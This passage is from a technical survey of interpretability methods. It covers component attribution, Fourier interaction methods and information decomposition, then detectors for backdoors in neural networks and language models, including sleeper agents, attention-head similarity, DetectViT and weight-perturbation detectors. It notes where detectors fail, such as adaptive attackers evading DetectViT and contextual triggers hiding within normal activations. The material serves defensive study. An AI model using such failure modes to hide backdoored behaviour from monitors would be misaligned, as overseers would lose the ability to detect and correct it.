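When half of the components are kept on average, at least 60 of the 100 remain in only 2.8% of runs. If the score is 1 in those runs and 0 in the others, σ² is 0.028 × 0.972, or about 0.028. With Δ = 0.013, the investigator needs about 10,400 runs. When 60% are kept on average, the behavior appears in 54% of runs. This raises σ² to 0.248, but Δ rises much more, to 0.081, so about 2,500 runs are enough. Fitting all the components in one linear regression reduces this to roughly 900, because the regression accounts for some of the variation that the other components cause.

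Estimating the Shapley values to the same precision by restoring the components one by one in random orders would take far more work. It would require about 1,600 orders of 100 runs each, because only one component gets credit in each order.

These figures assume that the investigator can ablate 40 to 50% of the candidates without breaking the rest of the model, which is plausible for a shortlist but not for a whole network. They also assume that the score has no other source of noise.

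### Linear attribution in large models

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used random masks on networks with up to 82,944 components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works as follows for each input:

1. Ablate a random 5 or 10% of the components and record the score.
2. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the model.
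3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which components were kept.

The coefficients are the components' estimated contributions. To test them, Shah and colleagues used the regression to predict the results of new random ablations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual scores when the researchers ablated 5% of the filters. Adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave a correlation of 0.34.

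A linear formula has no interaction terms, but its coefficients can still include part of an interaction. Ablating only one member of a backup pair has no effect, but if 5% of components are missing in each run, each member has an average effect of about 0.05. This helps explain how random masks can predict joint ablations better than single ablations do. The correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and interactions may account for some of it.

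Ablating only a small fraction of components keeps the model working, but it prevents COAR from detecting sets that fail only when many members are ablated. In the 60-of-100 set, a member matters only when exactly 59 of the other 99 work. With 90% of components kept, the chance of that is about two in a quadrillion, so an investigator could run COAR for years without seeing any member matter.

COAR did find sets that were useful for editing. In ResNet-50, ablating eight filters reduced accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing overall accuracy. In a smaller classifier with a planted backdoor, the researchers compared the filters' contributions on ten pairs of images, with and without the trigger. Ablating 25 of the 2,306 filters then raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than 1%. This experiment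 required knowing the trigger in advance.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, rather than purely random masks, to learn a ranking of the candidates from the effects of sets of different sizes. The compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

### The Fourier expansion

A linear regression can find members of a joint mechanism, but it doesn't identify which components interact. Adding a term for every possible interaction quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred components form about 75 million groups of five. A Fourier expansion makes it possible to look for the few large interactions without listing them all. It writes the score as a sum with one term for each set of components T:

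v(S) = sum over T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of members of T that are in S).

Each term includes a factor of +1 or −1 that changes sign whenever the investigator switches one member of T on or off. The coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) times this factor over all subsets S.

For a backup pair, F(∅) is 3/4, and F({A}), F({B}) and F({A,B}) are all −1/4. For a pair needed together, F(∅) is 1/4, F({A}) and F({B}) are again −1/4, and F({A,B}) is +1/4. The sign of F({A,B}) therefore distinguishes the two cases.

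The coefficients also provide the other measures of credit. Multiplying a single component's coefficient by −2 gives its average effect when half of the components are kept. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its average interaction over all states of the other components. The Shapley value is

φ(i) = −2 × sum of F(T)/|T| over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

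In the two-of-three set, each single component's coefficient is −1/4, each pair's is 0, and the triple's is +1/4. The formula gives −2 × (−1/4 + 1/12) = 1/3, as before.

### Decoding interactions with SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the large Fourier coefficients when there are few of them and each involves few components. The paper applies the method by masking words or sentences in a prompt instead of ablating parts of the model, but the mathematics is the same.

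The method first chooses 256 masks with a particular algebraic structure and runs the model with each to get a score. A Fourier transform of these scores sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and sums each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient.

The next step identifies which set each large coefficient belongs to. The method reruns the same masks with certain words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, the coefficient for words 3 and 7 changes sign when only word 3 is switched, but not when both are. The pattern of sign changes over several such runs identifies the members of the set. Kang and colleagues choose the switches using an error-correcting code, so that the method can still identify the set when the scores are noisy.

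After the method identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient's contribution from the other measurements. This may leave only one large coefficient in a bin that held two, so the method repeats the decoding until it finds no more. It sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways, since two that share a bin in one sorting will probably be in separate bins in another.

The method needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs for n words, where 5 is roughly the size of the largest interaction it can reliably decode. This gives about 25,000 runs for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000.

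Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, show why it can be worth looking for interactions. They gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem with a clear correct answer, which the model chose only 8% of the time. A Shapley method identified individual occurrences of the word "trolley" as important, but replacing them with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

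SPEX would not help with the 60-of-100 set, because that set has many coefficients and, apart from the constant, none is larger than 0.007. Single components account for about 15% of the variance, the 4,950 pairs for about 28%, and larger groups for the rest. A simple regression works better because it pools evidence about each component and doesn't depend on any one interaction being large.

### ProxySPEX and its trees

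Even 25,000 runs can be too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by about ten times by fitting a cheaper model to the scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks and record the scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
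3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough on the two tasks where the researchers checked.
4. Optionally re-estimate those coefficients by regression, if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The conversion is exact. For a backup pair, a tree predicts 1 if A works. If A doesn't, it predicts 1 if B works and 0 if not. At each branching point, the method averages the expansions of the two branches, then adds terms for half the difference between them. The branch without A has coefficients of 1/2 for ∅ and −1/2 for {B}, while the branch with A has only the constant 1. Their average is 3/4 for ∅ and −1/4 for {B}. Half the difference, (without A − with A)/2, gives −1/4 for {A} and −1/4 for {A,B}. These are the same four coefficients as before.

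Using a tenth as many runs made the whole analysis only about three times faster for a small text classifier and five times faster for a model that matches images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

### Do large interactions come with smaller ones?

Decision trees are built greedily, so they tend to find an interaction only if some of its members have a visible effect on their own. ProxySPEX therefore depends on large interactions being accompanied by smaller ones among the same members, a property that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy.

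The direct subset rate measures how often the subsets of a set with a large coefficient also have large coefficients. Each set with one of the k largest coefficients has several subsets that can be formed by dropping one member. The rate is the share of these subsets whose coefficients are also among the k largest, averaged over the k sets. It was consistently above 80% on 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning.

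That evidence has two weaknesses for finding joint mechanisms. The researchers measured interactions between masked words and image patches, so the result may not carry over to attention heads or neurons. A high average can also hide large interactions that have no smaller counterparts. The two-of-three set, for example, has five nonzero coefficients: the constant, the three singles and the triple. The constant and the singles each score 1, but the triple scores 0 because every pair has a coefficient of zero. The rate is therefore exactly 80%, even though the only interaction in the set violates the assumption completely. Trees can still learn this set because each component has an average effect of 1/2 on its own.

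Parity is harder. Suppose all ten bits are 1 on a given prompt, and zeroing a component flips its bit. The output is then right whenever the investigator zeroes an even number of components. The only nonzero coefficients are 1/2 for the constant and 1/2 for the set of all ten. A tree's predictions don't improve until it has split on all ten components. Butler and colleagues confirmed the general problem when the boosted trees performed poorly on artificial functions made of ten five-way interactions, with none of the interactions' subsets included.

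An investigator can at least check the trees' predictions on masks not used to fit them. If the predictions are poor, the largest interactions found using the trees may be wrong. But even predictions that are accurate on average can miss a rare mechanism that few random masks affect.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They used 231 multiple-choice questions about US history, 120 for fitting the method and the rest for testing. They studied three groups of layers, each with 96 heads. For each group, they measured accuracy 5,000 times, each time with a random subset of the group's heads zeroed. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so one group took roughly two and a half hours on one GPU.

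The table gives Butler and colleagues' breakdown of the fitted model's variation into parts due to single heads, interactions within a layer, and interactions between layers.

| Layers | Single heads (%) | Interactions within a layer (%) | Interactions between layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| 14–16 | 67 | 23 | 10 |
| 30–32 | 51 | 39 | 10 |

Interactions matter more in later layers, and nearly all of the increase comes from interactions between heads in the same layer. Those heads work in parallel and can't pass information to one another, so the interaction must come from how the rest of the model uses their combined output.

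Some of the measured interaction may also come from the experiment itself. After zeroing some heads in a layer, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads remained. Removing one head therefore changed the strength of every other head in the same layer, which can create interactions even between heads that contribute independently. They applied this scaling to all three groups, so it alone doesn't explain why the interactions grow with depth.

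The accuracy score could also contribute to the measured interaction. Components that contribute independently to a logit can look redundant when only the final answer counts, as with the six components that each supply part of the answer "Rome". Repeating the study with logit differences and without the scaling would show how much of the interaction comes from the model itself.

The fitted interactions nevertheless helped predict which heads the model could do without. When the researchers used them to choose which heads to keep, ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both a linear method and the best of 5,000 random choices. This held at all three levels of pruning in all three groups of layers, with reported gains of 1 to 11%. The interactions may be less informative about the intact model, because the random masks removed about half of the heads in each group.

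### Redundant and synergistic information

All of these methods intervene on the model. Information decomposition instead uses recorded activations to ask what two components reveal about a target, such as the model's answer. It divides this information into four parts:

- redundant information, which either component provides
- information unique to the first component
- information unique to the second component
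- synergistic information, which only the two together provide.

If two components carry the same bit and that bit determines the answer, they provide one bit of redundant information about the answer. If each component instead carries one of two independent random bits and the answer is their parity, neither component is informative alone, but together they provide one bit of synergistic information.

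Most cases are less clear, because standard information theory doesn't provide enough equations. Let I₁ and I₂ be the information that each component provides alone, and I₁₂ the information they provide together. Then

- I₁ = redundant + unique to the first,
- I₂ = redundant + unique to the second, and
- I₁₂ = redundant + both unique parts + synergistic.

The three equations have four unknowns, so researchers must define one of them separately, usually redundancy. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the answer is 1 only when two independent random bits are both 1. Each bit alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the answer, and together they provide 0.811. Established definitions give redundancy values from 0 to 0.311 bits, so synergy ranges from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. The equations fix only the difference between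 synergy and redundancy, at 0.189 bits.

This example also shows that redundant information is different from having a backup. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout, the answer becomes 1 when either bit is 1, but the amounts of information stay the same because they don't depend on labels. The decomposition therefore gives identical results for two components that must work together and two that can replace each other, although ablation can distinguish them. Van Santen and colleagues likewise note that claims about mechanism require assumptions from outside the recorded data.

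### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite models. They gave each model prompts covering six kinds of task, from grammar to emotional understanding, and recorded the size of every attention head's output over 100 generated tokens. For DeepSeek, they used experts instead of heads. They then measured how much information the current activity of each pair of heads or experts provided about the pair's activity at the next token.

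The researchers averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs with other heads, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, while those in early and late layers were relatively redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

Ablation gave the ranking some support. Removing heads or experts in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random ones, and adding it to the most redundant ones reduced accuracy the least. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning improved a small math model more when only the more synergistic half of its heads was trained than when only the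 redundant half or a random half was. Supervised training showed no such difference.

These results could reflect layer position rather than synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle of the model, while the random heads come from all layers. Damage to the middle layers might affect predictions more, whichever heads are involved. A random control that takes as many heads from each layer as the synergistic set does would test this.

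The measurements also capture the size of a head's output but not its direction, so a head that promotes "Rome" and one that promotes "Paris" can look the same. And because the target is the heads' own future activity, high synergy doesn't necessarily mean that two heads jointly produce a particular behavior. An investigator could use the ranking to pick candidate heads, but would still need to ablate them and measure the behavior.

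Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend the general approach but acknowledge that the study of the core measured only pairs. Rosas also co-wrote that study. Averaging over many pairs doesn't reveal information that requires three or more components. In the ten-bit parity case, no pair of components provides any information about the output, and neither does any group of nine.

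A full decomposition would include these larger groups, but its number of parts grows so quickly that computing it becomes intractable with six or more components. Riedl and Rosas suggest analyzing small subsets, such as all triples, or using a summary called O-information, which measures the net balance of redundancy and synergy in a whole group. O-information is much easier to compute, but a group with equal redundancy and synergy can score zero, just as the two-of-three set does on the pairwise Shapley index.

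## Detecting backdoors from whole activation patterns

An overseer deciding whether to hold back a model's output needs an alarm, but may not need to know which components produced the output. An alarm can use thousands of activations at once, so it can work even when each activation alone carries too little information to stand out. Researchers usually test alarms on models with planted backdoors because they know which inputs contain the trigger.

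### Adding up weak signals

The usual measure of an alarm is its AUC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both kinds of input follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the trigger raises the average score by d standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

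Suppose a trigger raises each of 100 features by 0.3 standard deviations. One feature alone gives an AUC of Φ(0.3/√2), or about 0.58. If each feature is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the trigger raises the sum of all 100 by 30. If the features also vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so the trigger raises it by 3 standard deviations and the AUC is about 0.98.

Even small correlations between the features can undo much of this gain. If every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the total has a variance of 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.05 = 595 and a standard deviation of 24.4, so d falls to 1.23 and the AUC to about 0.81. Adding more features of the same kind hardly helps, because d cannot exceed 0.3/√0.05 = 1.34, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

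The correlations do this damage because the features tend to rise and fall together, which looks just like the effect of the trigger. If the trigger instead raised 50 of the features and lowered the other 50, a detector could subtract the second group from the first. The shared variation would cancel, and the AUC would be back above 0.98. In general, the best weighted sum of the features achieves

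d² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where δ lists the shifts and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

These figures are all for a detector that knows which way each feature shifts. Without triggered examples, it may only be able to measure how far an input is from normal, for instance by summing the squares of the standardized features. In the independent case, this sum averages 100 on normal inputs and 109 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the AUC is only 0.67. If the detector also includes 900 features that the trigger doesn't affect, the AUC falls to 0.56.

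A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful detector either. With d = 3 and an AUC of 0.98, a threshold that flags one normal input in a thousand catches only 46% of triggered inputs.

### When only the correlations change

A trigger could also change how features vary together without changing any feature's mean or variance. Suppose 100 features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They are independent on normal inputs, but on triggered inputs every pair has a correlation of 0.05.

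No single feature can reveal the trigger, because each feature has the same distribution with or without it. A weighted sum of the features doesn't work either, because any such sum is symmetric around zero on inputs with and without the trigger, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The sum of the squared features also has the same average, 100, in both cases.

The trigger raises the variance of the features' total from 100 to 595, so totals far from zero, whether positive or negative, become more common. Squaring the total gives a usable score, with an AUC of about 0.75. The square includes the product of every pair of features, so it combines thousands of tiny correlations.

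This detector works only because it squares the right sum. An investigator with a batch of suspect inputs can look for that sum by comparing the batch's covariance matrix with that of normal inputs and finding the direction in which variance increased most. An investigator with labeled examples can instead train a nonlinear classifier. This may be the only option if the change involves three or more features jointly, since a covariance test would miss a change in their parity.

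### Scanning for one compromised neuron

Early detectors often looked for individual neurons linked to a backdoor. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), from 2019, ran an image classifier on normal inputs, raised the activations of its neurons, and checked whether the classifier then assigned many different images to the same wrong class. It then searched for an image pattern that would activate the neurons with the strongest effects. If adding the pattern to images caused the same error, ABS reported a backdoor.

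In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested ABS on classifiers from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. ABS failed on one classifier because the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, and ABS searched for patterns using only the top ten. Over the competition's first four rounds, ABS judged 69% of models correctly on average. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, who report that it was 20% more accurate.

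ABS also produced false alarms. One clean model confused two similar traffic signs when the researchers added a patch resembling the symbol on one of them, and ABS flagged this natural feature as a planted trigger.

In the recorded miss, a single neuron carried the backdoor, but ABS ranked it too low. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) had already warned of a harder case, in which many neurons each carry a small part of the trigger's effect. They argued, without testing it, that detecting unusual activations would then be "nearly impossible". This is a fair warning about examining neurons separately, but it is too pessimistic about a detector that combines them when the direction of their shifts is known.

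### Where backdoors sit

Some backdoors in language models are concentrated in a few layers and heads. Lin, Yu and colleagues (*Backdoor Collapse*, 2025) ablated individual heads in a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B by making each one spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. In the layers that mattered most, ablating a single head reduced the backdoor's success rate by 40, 48 or 54% on average, depending on the trigger.

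For one of the triggers, the reductions ranged only from 39.8 to 43.2%. If three or more heads each account for about 40% of the effect, their separate effects add up to more than 100%. By the sign rule for removals, the heads may depend on one another, or disturbing any head in the layer may be enough to interfere. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the backdoor is in a particular layer than that it is in any one head.

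*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes attention heads in backdoored BERT models that shift their attention to the trigger when it appears. Some of these heads normally attend to a word that carries the sentence's meaning, such as "brilliant" in a film review, and others to separators between sentences. Pruning the heads improved accuracy on triggered inputs, so they contributed to the backdoor.

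Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied a backdoor in a model that reasons in hidden states. Ablating any single head had almost no effect on the backdoor, but a linear probe separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly.

The components that show a backdoor most clearly may not control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study backdoors that make a model answer in French. In layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features were among the top 20 contributors to the French output on 68 to 92% of prompts. But ablating all three slightly raised the share of French answers, from 71% to 77%, and artificially activating any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time. These features probably help produce the French text after earlier layers have already determined the language. Monitoring them could still help detect the backdoor.

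### Heads that become too similar

Different attention heads usually attend to different parts of the input. If a trigger makes several heads attend to the same part, a detector can detect the unusual similarity between them, even if each head looks normal on its own.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, tested this in three backdoored versions of Llama 2. For each head, they took the attention weights from the generated tokens to the prompt and wrote them as one long vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between heads:

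similarity = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).

Suppose two heads divide their attention over three tokens as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Their similarity is 0.33. If a trigger changes the weights to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the similarity rises to 0.995.

The researchers measured the 99th percentile of similarity between heads, the value that only the most similar 1% of head pairs exceed. On triggered inputs it rose from 0.915 to 0.992 in one model, from 0.885 to 0.972 in another and from 0.930 to 0.995 in the third. These are averages over many inputs or pairs, so they don't show how often an alarm on a single input would be right. Some heads are also very similar on normal inputs, so a detector has only a small increase to detect.

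Jin and colleagues propose treating high similarity as a warning sign of a backdoor, but their main results are about repairing backdoored models. They retrained the suspicious heads to behave more like the others, which cut the backdoors' success rates from 86–97% to 11–25% on two text-generation tasks with Llama 2.

### Disagreement between heads in image models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, do report detection and false alarm rates, for vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many also have a summary token that gathers information about the whole image. DetectViT reads how each head divides the summary token's attention among the patches, and calculates two scores:

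- The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between heads in the same layer. It is high when the heads all attend to the same patches.
- The entropy variance score measures how much the heads differ in focus. Entropy is low for a head that attends to a few patches and high for one that attends to many, so the variance is high when some heads are narrowly focused and others are not.

The detector takes each score's highest value across all layers. It raises an alarm if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean calibration images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

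The researchers tested four backdoored models. The last column of the table covers seven sources of calibration images, with 64 or 128 images from each.

| Backdoor and model | Triggered images detected (%) | False alarms, default calibration (%) | False alarms, all calibration sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT, in DeiT | 100 | 1.58 | 1.58–10.37 |
| TrojViT, in DeiT | 90.8 | 5.94 | 3.66–20.33 |
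| BadCLIP, in CLIP | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17–9.20 |
| BadVision, in LLaVA | 96 | 3.00 | 0.16–9.15 |

Both scores were necessary. On the LLaVA model, the consistency score alone detected nothing, while the entropy variance score detected 96% of triggered images. On the other three models, the consistency score accounted for most of the detections.

If the scores of clean images followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the calibration images' scores, the two thresholds together would flag fewer than 0.3% of clean images. The actual rate for TrojViT was about 20 times that, even with the default calibration set. The calibration images apparently weren't similar enough to the test images.

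False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. In the tests, 5% of the images contained triggers. At that rate, 1,000 images sent to the LLaVA model would produce about 48 correct alarms and 29 false ones. If only one image in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 300 false alarms for every correct one.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works. In the LLaVA case, the detector caught none of the triggered images, although the backdoor's success rate dropped from 99% to 35%. An undetected backdoor that works a third of the time is still a serious problem, though Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the two scores without destroying the backdoor.

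### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation vector h by computing the weighted sum u · h, where u is a chosen direction. With enough triggered and normal examples, an investigator can fit u directly. Choosing a useful direction without having seen the trigger is harder.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected backdoors from activation patterns in "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their probe achieved an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. They attributed this result to the wide gap between the models' activations on triggered and normal inputs.

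A similar probe did much worse on less conspicuous behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that answer normally when the prompt names certain characters and follow a faulty rule when it names others. They fitted a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, expecting that the faulty rule might produce activations similar to those for a misconception. In Mistral, the probe's average AUC was 0.64, and on addition problems it was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

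How well this kind of probe works therefore depends on how accurately the investigator guesses what the hidden behavior resembles. Such a guess worked very well for the sleeper agents, but their activations were unusually easy to separate.

### Distance from normal activations

An investigator with no guess about the behavior can look for any activation that differs from normal. The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

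D² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of activations on trusted inputs. The distance takes normal correlations into account. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are one unit above average, D² is about 1. If one is a unit above average and the other a unit below, D² is 20, because features that normally rise together have moved apart.

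Some layers separate triggered inputs much better than others. *DUP* (2025) therefore adds up the distances over selected layers and combines the total with a measure of how activations change from one layer to the next.

Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors only to easy questions with the normal characters, then tested them on harder questions with new names. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Several detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on addition. On questions about city populations, the average AUC across all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule.

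Other detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks and layers as the Mahalanobis detector. Its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that measured distance from neighboring trusted examples, and 0.99 with those of one that counted unfamiliar autoencoder features. Detectors that used estimated ablation effects were less alike, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the results.

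The best results came from a detector that used a whole batch of test inputs. It rescaled the activations so that trusted inputs had the same variance in every direction, then gave extra weight to the direction in which the test batch varied most. Its average AUC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that judged inputs one at a time. Mixing normal and anomalous inputs in a batch adds variance even if the two groups differ only in their average activations, so this result doesn't show that the correlations between features had changed. A batch detector also needs several anomalous inputs, so it may miss the first one.

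### Changing all the weights slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They ask whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs. Their detector works as follows:

1. Sample many slightly different versions of the model by making small random changes to its weights.
2. Measure each version's loss on the trusted inputs.
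3. Measure its loss on the new input, counting the original model's output as correct.
4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on the trusted inputs, and raise an alarm if the average correlation is low.

If two inputs use the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. With this method, nobody has to choose which neurons, heads or features to examine, so a mechanism spread over thousands of them is no harder to handle.

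The table compares its AUC with those of detectors that use activations. The models in the last two rows are versions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Correlation with trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Fact about the user, inferred from context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
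| Designed to evade activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contextual trigger is probably hard to detect with distance measures because the model also represents facts about users on normal inputs, so the triggered activations may lie well within the normal range. A probe fitted to the triggering fact might still separate them from normal activations.

These AUCs are somewhat favorable, because Keenan and colleagues counted only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, giving normal answers without the trigger and the planted response with it. Their method also takes far more computation than a distance score, which needs only a single run. They suggest first using a detector that needs little computation, with a low threshold, then applying their method to the inputs it flags. This saves computation, but any triggered input that the first detector misses never reaches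 the better one.

### What the detectors need

Each method replaces knowledge about the model's components with some other requirement.

| Detector | What the investigator needs | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to the backdoor | Triggered and normal examples | The next backdoor uses a different direction |
| Probe fitted to a related contrast | A good guess about the behavior | The behavior doesn't resemble the guess |
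| Distance from normal | Trusted inputs | The trigger's effect lies within normal variation |
| Excess variance in a batch | Trusted inputs and several triggered ones | The trigger appears only once |
| Comparison of heads | Attention weights and clean calibration inputs | The trigger doesn't change the relation being measured |
| Correlation with trusted inputs | Trusted inputs, gradients and many runs | The trusted inputs already use the hidden mechanism |

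Trusted inputs are harder to obtain than they sound because the investigator has to trust both the model's answers and how it processes the inputs. A few mistakes in choosing them may be tolerable, since Keenan and colleagues found that detection declined only gradually as the share of trusted inputs containing the trigger rose to 5%.

The investigator also has to choose a threshold. One option is to allow a fixed rate of false alarms on the trusted inputs, such as 5%, but the rate may be much higher once the detector is in use if the inputs change. In their image experiments, Keenan and colleagues instead gave each detector the threshold that produced its best result. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an overseer without triggered examples couldn't choose a threshold this way.

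### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector that flags anything unusual will also flag harmless inputs unlike those in the trusted set. In one of Johnston and colleagues' tasks, a set of science questions, the answer was unintentionally "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. The best detector for Mistral reached an AUC of only 0.64, possibly because the change in answers made normal inputs look anomalous too.

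Detectors can also succeed for the wrong reason. The original version of these tasks used one name for normal behavior and another for the faulty rule. When the researchers used many names and tested on new ones, Mahalanobis detection on Mistral stayed the same or got worse on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success probably came from recognizing an unfamiliar name.

The opposite error is to miss a real backdoor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT can't recognize one that responds to natural features instead of an artificial pattern.

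With enough flagged inputs, Keenan and colleagues' method may help distinguish these possibilities. In one backdoored image classifier, they compared how the losses on different images changed together. Triggered images, adversarial images (altered to cause errors) and images from another dataset formed different clusters. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs for each backdoor also formed their own cluster. An investigator could examine a few inputs from each cluster instead of every flagged input, but would still have to work out which clusters were harmless.

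### After the alarm

An alarm shows that an input produced an unusual internal state, not that the model's answer was wrong. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule gave the normal answer, and 0.79 where it gave a different one. Detecting the rule when the answer is normal could be useful, because it might reveal the problem before it causes an error. The result could also mean that the detector was responding to the names in the prompt.

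The part of a model where a detector finds signs of a backdoor may not be the part that contains it. The TrojViT backdoor is in the final classifier, but DetectViT detected 90.8% of its triggered images by examining the attention layers, because the trigger attracts the heads' attention. Ablating those heads to remove the backdoor would target the wrong part of the model.

Alarms that monitor a model in use also can't detect a trigger that nobody has entered. Before release, an auditor has to find a triggering input or examine the model in some other way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an unsuccessful search for a backdoor's trigger, which was a deployment tag. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, but none of them set off the backdoor. The investigators learned what the trigger was about, but they still didn't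 have an input on which to study the mechanism.

When a detector raises an alarm while the model is in use, it gives the investigator an input that produces the unusual behavior. The investigator can shorten or reword this input until the behavior stops, which gives two similar prompts, one that produces the behavior and one that doesn't. Activation patching and the joint searches need such a pair to start looking for the components responsible.

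## Confirming a set and measuring what a method misses

A search selects a set of components because ablating it had a large effect on the model's behavior on the investigator's prompts. Among thousands of candidate sets, ablating some will have a large effect on those prompts by chance, and ablating others will damage the model so broadly that any behavior would suffer. The investigator therefore has to test the chosen set again, on new prompts and against controls.

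Heimersheim and Nanda recommend that during the search, the original and altered prompts differ in one narrow respect, which helps show what each component tracks. For confirmation, they recommend prompts that differ in everything the proposed mechanism handles. With the Mary and John sentences, that means changing all the names.

### Ablating the members singly and together

Suppose a search has linked six of a model's 144 attention heads to a behavior. (The numbers here are invented.) Before testing these six heads, the investigator writes down how to score the behavior, how to ablate the heads, which prompts to use, and what result would count against the set. The score is a logit difference, and the intact model averages 3.00 on 400 prompts that the search did not use.

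Ablating the heads one at a time lowers the score by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05, a total of 0.20. Ablating all six together lowers it by 1.80. The joint effect exceeds the sum by 1.60, so by the sign rule the heads are at least partly redundant.

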